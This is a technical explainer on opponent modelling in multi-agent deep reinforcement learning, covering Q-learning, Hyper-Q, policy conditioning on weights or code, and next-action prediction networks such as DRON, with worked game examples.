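# Opponent modelling in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning: how agents infer each other's policies, and what it costs

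## Why a learning agent needs to know what others will do

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and the reward one agent gets for an action depends on what the others do. A driver who pulls out at a junction does well or badly depending on whether the oncoming car slows down. Opponent modelling means inferring another agent's policy, actions, goal or type from its behaviour in order to choose better actions.

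Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace opponent modelling to the beginnings of game theory and list computer poker, negotiation, simulated robot soccer and human-robot interaction among the fields that took it up. Deep neural networks later made it possible to learn such models in environments too large for hand-written descriptions of behaviour. A complete policy is still hard to infer from a few minutes of play, so many researchers have looked for something smaller to infer that works nearly as well.

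### The game and the learner

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable stochastic game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with n agents and an environment with state s. At each step, all agents choose actions a₁, …, aₙ at the same time. A transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives agent i its reward. The game is partially observable because each agent sees only part of the state, as a poker player sees only some of the cards. Instead of s, agent i receives an observation oᵢ, whose probability depends on the new state and the actions just taken. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less.

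Both P and every Rᵢ depend on the actions of all agents, and this dependence is the source of the difficulty. With only one agent, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. If that agent also sees the full state, it becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard problem of single-agent reinforcement learning. If all agents share one reward function, the game is purely cooperative, which *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats as an important subclass.

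A policy π(a | o) gives the probability that an agent takes action a when it observes o. A single observation may omit something that mattered earlier, so the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the policy depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The ego agent, agent 1, does the modelling, and training maximises its reward. The subscript −1 refers to all the other agents together, so a₋₁ is their joint action and π₋₁ is their joint policy.

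Many learning methods work through a Q-function, the expected future reward of taking an action in a situation and then following a given policy. Q-learning estimates this quantity for the best policy. After moving from s to s′ by action a and receiving reward r, the agent applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which combines the reward just received with the best value available at the next state. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the conditions under which the estimates converge to the right values: finitely many states and actions, endless visits to every pair of them, and suitably shrinking learning rates. They also stress that the method's intended home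 is a stationary environment with a single agent.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network with weights θ. The agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory and draws random batches from it. It then adjusts θ to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a; θ) and the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), where θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. The algorithm updates θ⁻ only occasionally so that the target stays fixed between updates. Random batches help because successive transitions are highly correlated, and networks train badly on correlated data. The method relies on old transitions still describing the environment, and they stop doing so when other agents learn.

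These formulas leave out the other agents. When they are included, the value of the ego agent's policy, π₁, also depends on the others' policies, π₋₁. The policy with the highest value against a given π₋₁ is a best response to it, and a different π₋₁ will often have a different best response. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) therefore cautions against treating such games as optimisation problems, since an optimal solution may not be well defined.

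### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors has a single state, so it is easy to compute how the best response depends on the opponent's policy. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, so it averages 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. The best response to this opponent is to play paper every time.

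Now let the opponent move its preference from rock to scissors.

| Opponent's mix (rock / paper / scissors) | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| one third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper has gone from the best choice to the worst, although the rules have not changed. An ego agent that learned to play paper and kept playing it now loses 25 points per hundred rounds, where it used to gain 25.

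Real players are harder to predict than a fixed mix of moves, but predicting them still improves a player's score. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 hand-written programs from competitions held in the early 2000s and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. A player that chooses uniformly at random averages zero against them. The best program, Greenberg, averages 288. It uses a set of predictors of its opponent's next move and plays whichever counter-strategy has done best so far.

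### Fixed opponents leave a single-agent problem

If the others' policies never change and depend only on the current state, the ego agent's problem simplifies drastically. Averaging over their actions gives new transition and reward functions:

P̄(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₋₁(a₋₁ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₋₁)

R̄(s, a₁) = Σ π₋₁(a₋₁ | s) R₁(s, a₁, a₋₁)

Both sums run over the others' joint actions a₋₁. The left-hand sides contain only the ego agent's own action, so the ego agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In the example, the 0.25 for paper is a value of R̄. The ego agent does not need to compute these averages or even know π₋₁. As it plays, it receives rewards and next states with the right frequencies because the opponent is in effect part of the environment.

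In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction to attack simulated humanoid robots. They froze policies that had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, then trained an adversary against each for 20 million steps with a standard single-agent algorithm. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, the best adversary stopped the runner in 86% of episodes without ever standing up, while a normally trained blocker stopped it in 47%. The adversary had no access to the runner's network weights and built no explicit model of the runner, which suggests that plain trial and error can be enough against a single frozen opponent.

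The reduction still holds under partial observability, but in a weaker form. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, that once one side's joint policy is fixed, the state transitions depend only on the other side's. But an opponent that acts on its own memory has hidden information, so the ego agent may face a partially observable problem even when it can see the game's state, and such problems can be very hard. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, measure a learner by its regret, the total by which it falls short of the best fixed policy in hindsight. They construct a small game and one unchanging, history-dependent opponent for which regret over K episodes of H steps must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of K and 2ᴴ. With 30 steps, 2ᴴ is about a billion. They prove a nearly identical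 bound for an opponent that draws one of H simple policies at random before each episode. Both games are worst cases built for the proof, and ordinary games have more structure to exploit. Still, the second game has the same form as most deep opponent-modelling experiments, in which the ego agent meets one of several fixed policies without being told which.

### Learning opponents break the reduction

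When the other agents are learning too, π₋₁ changes during training, and P̄ and R̄ change with it, so the ego agent's Q-values become out of date. This change in an agent's learning problem, caused by changes in the other agents' policies, is called non-stationarity. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), single-agent algorithms suffice against opponents that do not learn but lose their guarantees against those that do.

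Two learners can keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If the first agent starts to favour paper, the second learns to favour scissors. The first then adapts to scissors, so the second must adapt again.

In independent Q-learning, each agent learns its own Q-function and treats the others as part of the environment, even though their policies change as they learn. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) attributes slow adaptation and trouble converging to good policies to the resulting non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues nonetheless note that independent learners scale well and often achieve good results in practice, and Ozdaglar (2021), in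 *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, presents simple independent learning rules that provably converge in zero-sum stochastic games. Independent learning therefore has no general guarantee of convergence, and its success depends on the game and the learning rule.

### What opponent modelling adds

An opponent-modelling agent tries to infer how the other agents behave. Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about another agent, such as its next action, class of behaviour or current goal. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) writes the most ambitious version as π̂₋₁ = m(h), where m maps the history h to an estimate of the others' policies, and the agent plays a best response to that estimate. When the opponent changes, the agent can revise the estimate and switch its response,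 which may take far less experience than relearning every Q-value from rewards.

The oldest such model is fictitious play, which predicts that an opponent will choose each action as often as it has in the past. After four rocks, two papers and two scissors, the estimate is the 50/25/25 mix above and the response is paper. Because fictitious play counts every past round equally, it adapts slowly when the opponent changes strategy. If an opponent plays rock 100 times and then only paper, the agent keeps playing paper until the opponent has played paper more than 200 times, because only then do the counts give scissors a higher expected payoff. An agent that counts only the last ten rounds switches after seven papers, but its estimates are much noisier when the opponent is playing a steady mix. Deep networks face the same trade-off and have to learn from data which parts of the history matter.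 *Policy-Conditioned Policies* points out that the other agent may also be modelling the ego agent, so a full prediction of its behaviour would include its guess about the ego agent's next move, and so on without end.

Albrecht and Stone explain that much of the early work on opponent modelling concerned competitive games such as chess, and the name stuck as the field widened. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues use "opponent" for every agent other than the ego agent, and so does *SOM* (2026), a study of agents that run on language models. The term includes teammates because predicting their actions poses the same inference problem. In level-based foraging, a common test environment, agents walk around a grid and collect food, and they can lift an item only if the levels of the agents standing next to it add up to at least the item's level. If an agent is too weak to lift an item alone, walking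 to it helps only if a partner comes too. The agent therefore has to work out what its partner is about to do, even when their interests coincide completely.

### Neighbouring methods

Three other responses to the same difficulty are easy to confuse with opponent modelling. One is the centralised critic, which relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. As *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) describes, training under this arrangement may use the observations and actions of all agents, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. A critic is a network that estimates values to guide the training of a policy, and a centralised critic takes every agent's observations and actions as input. Given all the actions, the probabilities of the next state no longer change when an agent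 changes its policy. This makes training steadier, though not completely steady, because the long-run value still depends on what the others will do later. The designer discards the critic after training, leaving a policy with no component dedicated to identifying the other agents, whereas an opponent model continues to make inferences during play. The two can be combined, and many opponent models also learn from other agents' data that is unavailable after training.

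Centralising the policy as well would go further, since one network would then choose every agent's action. Papoudakis and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that the output of such a network grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions. A centralised policy also doesn't help against agents that the designer does not control.

An agent can avoid the need to know its opponent by computing an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing its policy alone; in rock-paper-scissors every player mixes the three actions equally. As the last row of the table shows, when one side plays the equal mix, both sides average zero whatever the other does. Liu and colleagues give the example of an opponent that plays rock for the first half of K games and paper for the second half. The equilibrium player earns nothing on average,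 while playing paper throughout earns K/2 and switching from paper to scissors at the right moment earns K. Against Lanctot and colleagues' 43 programs, an agent trained to approximate the equilibrium was likewise hard to exploit but finished slightly below zero. Exploiting a particular opponent means leaving the equilibrium, which exposes the ego agent to losses if its model is wrong. Teammates face a different problem, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, so a newcomer still needs to find out which one the locals use.

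Opponent shaping tries to change how other agents learn. The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to increase its value V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against an opponent with parameters θ₂. A LOLA learner instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step the opponent is about to take to raise its own value. That step depends on θ₁, and LOLA differentiates through it, so the agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the opponent learns next. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where most independent learners end up betraying each other, LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat and cooperate. The 2019 survey classifies LOLA as opponent modelling, while *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) treats it as a separate line of work. The separation is useful here because predicting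 how an opponent will change is a different aim from causing that change, though a shaping agent still needs some model of the opponent's learning.

### Fixed populations and adapting opponents

Experiments on opponent modelling differ in whether the opponents themselves change. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues separate single-episode modelling, in which the ego agent meets a randomly drawn opponent policy in each episode, from cross-episode modelling, in which it repeatedly meets the same opponents as they evolve. They class opponent shaping as cross-episode. Their own work is single-episode, with one fixed set of policies for training and another, possibly overlapping, for testing. The foraging experiments of Papoudakis and colleagues are also single-episode. They prepared ten policies for the modelled agent, drew one at random for each episode, and never told the ego agent which it was.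 They note that this can equally be seen as a single-agent problem with ten different tasks, in which the agent must recognise the current task from what it sees.

A fixed policy can still produce changing behaviour. One of the rock-paper-scissors programs always plays to beat its opponent's most frequent choice so far, so its moves can change during a match even though its rule doesn't. An agent can learn to play well against such programs by training against them. Lanctot and colleagues trained IMPALA, a single-agent deep reinforcement learning algorithm with a recurrent network, against all 43 programs, and it reached an average return of about 220 per match. The same algorithm reached only 16 when it trained against a separately learning copy of itself. This gap isn't due to non-stationarity alone, because the agent trained against its copy had not trained against any of the test programs.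 When ten programs were held out of training, which gives a fairer measure of general skill, the return against those ten fell to between 120 and 130.

Opponents that adapt across episodes pose a harder problem. The learner cannot judge another policy by what it would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, because the opponent would have reacted to that policy too. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, therefore compare the learner with the best policy it could have played from the start, counting the opponent's reactions to it. They prove that an opponent with unlimited memory of the learner's past policies can make the learner's shortfall against that policy grow in proportion to the number of episodes. They also give algorithms whose average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero if the opponent responds only to a limited number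 of recent policies, responds the same way over time, and responds similarly to similar policies.

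## Conditioning on another agent's whole policy

The most complete remedy for non-stationarity is to make the other agents' policies an input to the Q-function and learn Q(s, a₁, π₋₁). When the others learn, their new policies are a different input, so the values learned for their old policies stay correct. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this turns each agent's task into a single-agent problem in a stationary environment, but also makes that environment much larger.

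### Hyper-Q

Tesauro turned this idea into an algorithm, Hyper-Q learning, in *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2003). A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over actions, such as playing rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Hyper-Q stores a value Q(s, y, x) for each combination of a state s, an estimate y of the opponents' mixed strategy and the agent's own mixed strategy x. Ordinary Q-learning assigns values to single actions and so produces a deterministic policy, which an adaptive opponent can learn to beat in rock-paper-scissors. Hyper-Q can learn to randomise because it assigns values to mixed strategies.

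At each step, the agent finds the mix x with the highest value for the current s and y, and draws an action from it. It receives a reward r, sees the next state s′ and the opponent's action, and revises its estimate from y to y′. Then it applies the update

Q(s, y, x) ← Q(s, y, x) + α [ r + γ maxₓ′ Q(s′, y′, x′) − Q(s, y, x) ]

This is the ordinary Q-learning update with the opponent's strategy added to the state. Because the target includes y′, the value of a mixed strategy depends on both its immediate reward and how it changes the opponent's next strategy.

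The enlarged problem is stationary only if the opponent's strategy changes in a regular way. Tesauro argues, without proof, that Hyper-Q should converge if the opponent's strategy never changes, evolves by a fixed rule of its own, or reacts to the current pair of strategies by a fixed rule. The argument fails if the opponent's rule depends on a longer history, or if the agent cannot estimate the opponent's strategy y accurately.

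The agent sees the opponent's actions but not the probabilities behind them. One way to estimate y is a moving average that, after each action, keeps 99.5% of the old estimate and gives 0.5% to the action just seen. The Bayesian alternative considers every mix on a grid and computes how probable each one is, given the history H of observed actions:

P(y | H) ∝ P(y) · Πₖ y(aₖ)^wₖ

Here y(aₖ) is the probability that the mix y gives to the action seen at step k. The starting probabilities P(y) are all equal, and the weight wₖ falls steadily from 1 for the latest action to 0 for one 200 steps old.

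Suppose every weight is 1 and the opponent has played four rocks, two papers and two scissors. The 50/25/25 mix makes that sequence 1.6 times as likely as the equal mix does, which is weak evidence. After 80 moves in the same proportions, the ratio is about 111. *Hyper-Q Learning of Mixed Strategies in Multi-Player Normal Form Games* (Tesauro, 2003) compared both kinds of estimate with an adapting player's true probability of playing rock. The Bayesian estimate generally tracked this probability better but was noisier, with large spikes whenever the player restarted from a random strategy.

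The Bayesian agent assigns a probability P(y | H) to every y instead of making a single estimate. It therefore updates the values for all y at once, scaling each change by that y's probability, and chooses the x with the highest expected value.

Tesauro tested Hyper-Q in rock-paper-scissors with a grid of 325 mixes for each player, so its table has 325² = 105,625 values. One opponent, Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent (IGA), has access to Hyper-Q's exact mix and shifts its own slightly in the direction that most raises its immediate payoff. The other, Policy Hill Climbing (PHC), uses only its own actions and rewards. It keeps a Q-value for each action and shifts its mix slightly towards the action with the highest value.

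Hyper-Q won more than it lost against both IGA and PHC. Against IGA, the Bayesian version lost the most at the start but ended clearly ahead of the moving-average version and close to an "omniscient" version that received the opponent's true mix. Some of the gains came after each random restart, but Hyper-Q also kept IGA cycling erratically between two probabilities of rock and two of paper, so IGA never settled on the equal mix. Against PHC, the Bayesian version did better than the omniscient one, a result Tesauro could not explain.

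Twenty years later, Gauderis, Denoodt and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Efficient Bayesian Ultra-Q Learning for Multi-Agent Games* but did not reproduce the gains. Averaged over 20 runs, every version drew with IGA, which this time settled on the equal mix. Their Bayesian agent lost 0.10 per round against PHC, whereas Tesauro's had gained about 0.17. (The paper's results rank the omniscient agent last against PHC, but its discussion ranks it first.) The experiments were not identical, because Tesauro had not published IGA's step size or how to choose y′ when the estimate covers many mixes, and Gauderis and colleagues had to choose both themselves. Hyper-Q's advantage over adaptive opponents therefore seems to depend on such details.

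### Sharing updates between similar strategies

Bayesian Hyper-Q updates the values of only one of its own mixes per step, the one it just played. Gauderis and colleagues proposed Bayesian Ultra-Q, which updates the whole table at every step on the assumption that similar mixes earn similar rewards. In a game with one state, the update is

Q(y, x) ← Q(y, x) + α · cos(x, x*) · P(y | H) · [ r + γ maxₓ′ Σ P(y′ | H′) Q(y′, x′) − Q(y, x) ]

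where x* is the mix the agent actually played and the sum runs over y′. The cosine similarity cos(x, x*) is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes with no action in common.

This sharing did not help in rock-paper-scissors, where Ultra-Q lost about 0.20 per round to PHC. Cosine similarity may be too coarse for this game. For example, a mix of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors has a similarity of 0.83 to a mix of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, so Ultra-Q gives each mix's results a large weight when estimating the other's value. But against an opponent that plays 50% paper and 25% each of rock and scissors, the rock-heavy mix loses about 0.06 per round and the scissors-heavy mix gains about 0.06.

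Ultra-Q did much better in a cooperative game with three actions and a shared reward. The agents average 1 if both choose the first action, −40 if one of them switches to the second, and −5 if both choose the third. Bayesian Hyper-Q agents still averaged about −12 after 600,000 steps, barely better than the −13.2 of random play. Ultra-Q agents initially moved towards the third action, but about halfway through they happened to try the first one together. The reward changed enough of the table that both agents moved towards the first action.

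Two omniscient Hyper-Q agents settled on the third action and averaged −5, although each knew the other's mixed strategy exactly. They had to change together to reach the better outcome, and knowing each other's current policy was not enough to make them do so.

### How the table grows

If probabilities come in steps of 1/m, the number of possible mixes over k actions is the binomial coefficient C(m + k − 1, k − 1). Steps of 0.05 mean m = 20, so three actions give C(22, 2) = 231 mixes and five give C(24, 4) = 10,626. Hyper-Q needs a value for every combination of one player's mix with the other's.

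| Actions | Mixes in steps of 0.05 | Pairs of mixes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 231 | 53,361 |
| 4 | 1,771 | 3,136,441 |
| 5 | 10,626 | 112,911,876 |
| 6 | 53,130 | 2,822,796,900 |

These counts assume that a player uses the same mix everywhere, but a policy can use a different mix in every state. With three actions and ten states, there are 231¹⁰ policies, or about 4 × 10²³. In level-based foraging on a 5×5 grid, two agents can occupy 600 pairs of squares. Even if the food never moves, with six actions the number of policies for one agent has more than 2,800 digits. Tesauro conceded that the grid scales badly and hoped that other ways of approximating the Q-function would make the method practical.

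### A network's weights as input

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so the direct equivalent of Hyper-Q is to give one agent the weights of the others. Foerster and colleagues considered this for small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each of three or five soldiers. Their networks have hidden layers of 128 units, and a layer joining 128 units to 128 units has 16,512 parameters (128 × 128 weights and 128 biases). Four separately trained teammates would therefore add 66,048 inputs from that layer alone, and connecting those inputs to a single 128-unit layer of the ego agent's network would take about 8.5 million more weights. If the teammates also took the ego agent's weights as input, their networks would have to grow too, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out that this creates a loop.

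Weight sharing reduces the number of inputs: if all four teammates run copies of one network, the layer contributes 16,512 numbers in total, and adding more copies does not increase this. If the ego agent also runs that network, the network would have to take its own weights as input. Opponents that someone else has trained will not share weights with the ego agent.

A learner would also have very little data for working out what the weights mean. Foerster and colleagues trained for 2,500 episodes with one training step after each, so the learner would see at most about 2,500 settings of those 66,048 numbers, all from one training run. They observed that, to use its replay memory properly, an agent only has to tell apart the policies that occur in it. They replaced the weights with two numbers, as the section on fingerprints explains.

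Conditioning on all parameters is feasible when policies are tiny. A policy that remembers only the last round of a repeated two-action game needs five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In repeated matrix games, *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) trained a value function that takes both players' policy parameters as input. The function estimates how much a player will earn over the coming learning steps, and the player adjusts its policy to increase that estimate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players trained with this method learned to extort their opponents.

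### Different weights, same behaviour

Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, changes a network's list of weights but not its behaviour. A layer of 128 units has 128! possible orderings, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵. Training runs from different random starts can also end in similar behaviour with very different weights. A Q-function that takes weights as input would have to learn that all these lists describe the same policy. In 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies* described this task as having no viable solution.

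A language model has since inferred the policies of very small networks from their weights. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a mid-size open model the 1,218 weights of each network, which played a repeated two-action game, and asked it to work out the program the network implemented. Crayton checked the model's answers against the networks on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, and 62 of 66 were right. Shuffling and rescaling the hidden units made no measurable difference.

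Crayton describes an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which a language model correctly named the game that each of four networks played. Each network had 17,253 weights. The reordering problem is therefore not insurmountable, but naming the game requires much less than predicting a network's every move. The four StarCraft teammates' single layer also has 54 times as many parameters as one of these networks. The model typically spent several thousand tokens of reasoning on one answer, which would be far too slow for an input that changes at every training step.

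### What behaviour leaves open

The ego agent usually cannot see its opponent's weights, so it has to infer the policy from the opponent's actions. These do not show what the opponent would do in situations that never came up.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why conditioning on an opponent's whole policy matters. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual betrayal 1, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim 0. One opponent always cooperates. Another, known as grim, cooperates until its partner first betrays it and then betrays forever. The two behave identically as long as the ego agent cooperates, but the best responses to them are opposite. With a discount factor of 0.9, constant betrayal earns 50 against the unconditional cooperator but only 14 against grim, while constant cooperation earns 30 against either. The ego agent can find out which one it faces only by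 betraying, and it cannot undo the damage if the opponent is grim. If these are the only two possibilities, betraying is worthwhile only when the probability of facing the unconditional cooperator is above 4/9.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a policy can be recovered in practice. They asked twelve language models to reconstruct 75 game-playing programs as working code from records of each program's play. Language models had written the original programs, which covered five games. The researchers then measured how much each reconstruction's actions differed from the original's in the same states of new matches. The best model reduced this difference by 72% relative to a simple starter program, and the weakest by 34%. Better software tools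 and more reasoning together cut another model's remaining error by almost half, so these figures are not an upper limit.

The models could also write their own opponents to steer the target into informative situations. This improved recovery in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, although the gains were mostly small and went to the stronger models. The score covers only states that arose in play, and the targets were fixed programs that did not react to probing. A learning opponent would be harder to reconstruct, because its early moves come from a policy it no longer uses.

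### How much of a policy a best response needs

Many different policies have the same best response. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, paper is best whenever the opponent plays rock more than a third of the time and scissors less than a third. Similar conditions hold for the other two moves. The ego agent therefore only needs to know which of three regions the opponent's mix lies in, whereas a grid in steps of 0.05 distinguishes 231 mixes. Near a border between regions, the agent can easily pick the wrong move, but this lowers its expected payoff only slightly because the competing moves earn almost the same.

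In longer games, the ego agent needs to know only how the opponent behaves in the situations that its own possible responses would lead to. These may include situations that current play never reaches. For example, an agent deciding whether to betray its opponent needs to know how the opponent would react, even if it ends up never doing so. If the opponent adapts, the agent also needs to know how the opponent's policy will change. The profit Tesauro reported against IGA depended on how IGA's mixed strategy would change next, which can't be determined from a label for one of three regions.

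Rahmani and colleagues tested whether an imperfect opponent model is still useful. Five language models wrote counter-strategies against 20 of the hidden programs, given the rules alone, a reconstructed program or the true source code. Every language model's average win rate was lowest with the rules alone and highest with the true code. Weaker language models gained the most from the extra information. Stronger ones gained less because they often found good counter-strategies within five rounds of trial and error. An imperfect opponent model can therefore provide some of the benefit of knowing the whole policy. Learned summaries, which a later section covers, are not meant to reproduce the policy.

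### Policies as source code

*Policy-Conditioned Policies* represents each policy as a Python program, which avoids the problems of conditioning on network weights. A short program can express a rule that would take a network thousands of weights, and a language model can read the program. Each agent receives the other's code directly, so it doesn't need to infer the other's policy. The paper considers sharing code reasonable for cooperative teams, whose members have no reason to deceive each other, and for training by self-play.

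The approach builds on program equilibrium, a game theory concept in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, because the program defects against any program that would defect against it.

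The 2025 method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, starts with a program for each of two agents and holds one fixed. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the fixed program and writes a response to it. The algorithm runs the new program for several episodes and gives the model the record and any errors so that it can revise the program. Then the agents swap roles. The algorithm returns the pair of programs that earned the highest total reward. These programs do not read each other during play, because the language model reads the opponent's program when it writes each response.

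The tests covered three small matrix games and level-based foraging on a 5×5 grid. In the matrix games, both agents always receive the same payoff. In one game, the payoff is 11 if both choose the first action, and it can be as low as −30 if their actions don't match. The agents found the best outcome almost immediately in all three games, and the published programs for the game with the −30 payoff play the first action every time. Foraging, in which both agents had to load every item together, was harder. Some episodes came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell late in the run, and some of the programs crashed.

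*Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station* (2026) notes that the algorithm replaces an agent's program without checking that the new one increases the agent's payoff, so a "best response" may be worse than the old program. None of the tests involved competition. The best evidence that reading an adversary's code helps comes instead from Rahmani and colleagues' experiment with the true source code.

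The published foraging programs also do some opponent modelling. Each one counts how often its partner has moved closer to each item over the last five steps, and gives a small bonus to the items the partner seems to favour. The language model wrote this routine even though it had the partner's complete source code, possibly because the partner picks its target at random, so the code gives the probability of each choice but not the choice the partner has just made.

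## Predicting another agent's next action

The ego agent can predict only an opponent's next action instead of reconstructing the opponent's whole policy. A next-action predictor is a network that takes the current situation, often with some recent history, and outputs a probability for each action available to the opponent.

Between 2016 and 2019, several groups built deep reinforcement learning agents that predicted other agents' next actions. These agents usually earned more reward than agents without predictors. The reason is less clear, because in some experiments the accompanying changes to the network mattered more than the predictions.

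### Learning from observed actions

Action prediction is supervised learning. As the agents play, the learner records each situation s together with the action a₂ that the other agent took in it. The predictor π̂, with weights φ, then minimises its average loss over M such pairs:

L(φ) = −(1/M) Σₖ log π̂(a₂ᵏ | sᵏ; φ)

Minimising the cross-entropy loss maximises the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the whole record. An action given a probability of 90% adds a loss of 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30, so confident mistakes add a large loss. The loss cannot reach zero if the opponent randomises. Against an opponent that picks uniformly among five actions, the best possible prediction is 20% for each, which gives a loss of log 5, or about 1.61, per action. A high loss can therefore mean a bad model or an unpredictable opponent.

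If the ego agent also has Q-values for pairs of actions, it can average them using the predicted probabilities:

Q(s, a₁) = Σ π̂(a₂ | s) Q(s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions a₂. This is explicit modelling: the network outputs a prediction, and a researcher can compare it with what the opponent did. In implicit modelling, the network receives information about the opponent but learns only from the ego agent's rewards. Its hidden units come to represent whatever about the opponent helps to estimate those rewards, and no output gives the opponent's next action.

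He et al. (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, favoured the implicit approach. They argued that an explicit model may need a prohibitive number of examples before it is useful, and that it is often unclear how a learner should act on predictions that may be wrong. They thought explicit models were better suited to games with hidden information, such as poker, where it is clear what the agent needs to predict.

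### DRON: a separate network for the opponent

*Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2019) describes the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON), by He and colleagues, as the first system to model opponents with deep reinforcement learning. DRON has a state network, which turns a description of the game into a hidden vector hˢ, and an opponent network, which turns statistics about the opponent's past behaviour into another hidden vector hᵒ.

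He et al. tried two ways of combining the two vectors. DRON-concat joins them end to end and passes the result through further layers, which output the Q-values. Those layers have to learn how the opponent's habits change the value of each action.

DRON-MoE builds in more structure with a mixture of experts. Each of K expert networks computes its own Q-values from hˢ alone, and a gating network uses hᵒ to decide how much weight each expert gets:

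Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(hˢ, a), with w = softmax( f(Wᵒhᵒ + bᵒ) )

The matrix Wᵒ and vector bᵒ are learned parameters, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a score zᵢ for each expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The weighted average of the experts has the same form as the average over predicted actions above, but each expert can represent a broad pattern of behaviour instead of a single move. The experts and the gate learn how to divide up the kinds of opponent from the Q-learning error alone.

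Suppose a soccer-playing agent has two experts and must either guard its goal or run forward. One expert values guarding at 0.6 and running at 0.1, which suits play against an attacking opponent. The other values guarding at 0.2 and running at 0.7, which suits play against a defensive one. If the opponent has been charging at the goal, the gate might give the experts scores of 2 and 0, which become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Guarding is then worth 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.55, and running is worth 0.17. If the opponent has been hanging back and the scores are reversed, guarding is worth 0.25 and running 0.63, even though the players and the ball can be in the same positions as before.

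### DRON at soccer

The first test was a soccer game for two players on a 6×9 grid. Each player can move in four directions or stand still. If both try to enter the same square, the one with the ball loses it. Carrying the ball into the opponent's goal scores one point and ends the game. After 100 steps without a goal, the game is a draw.

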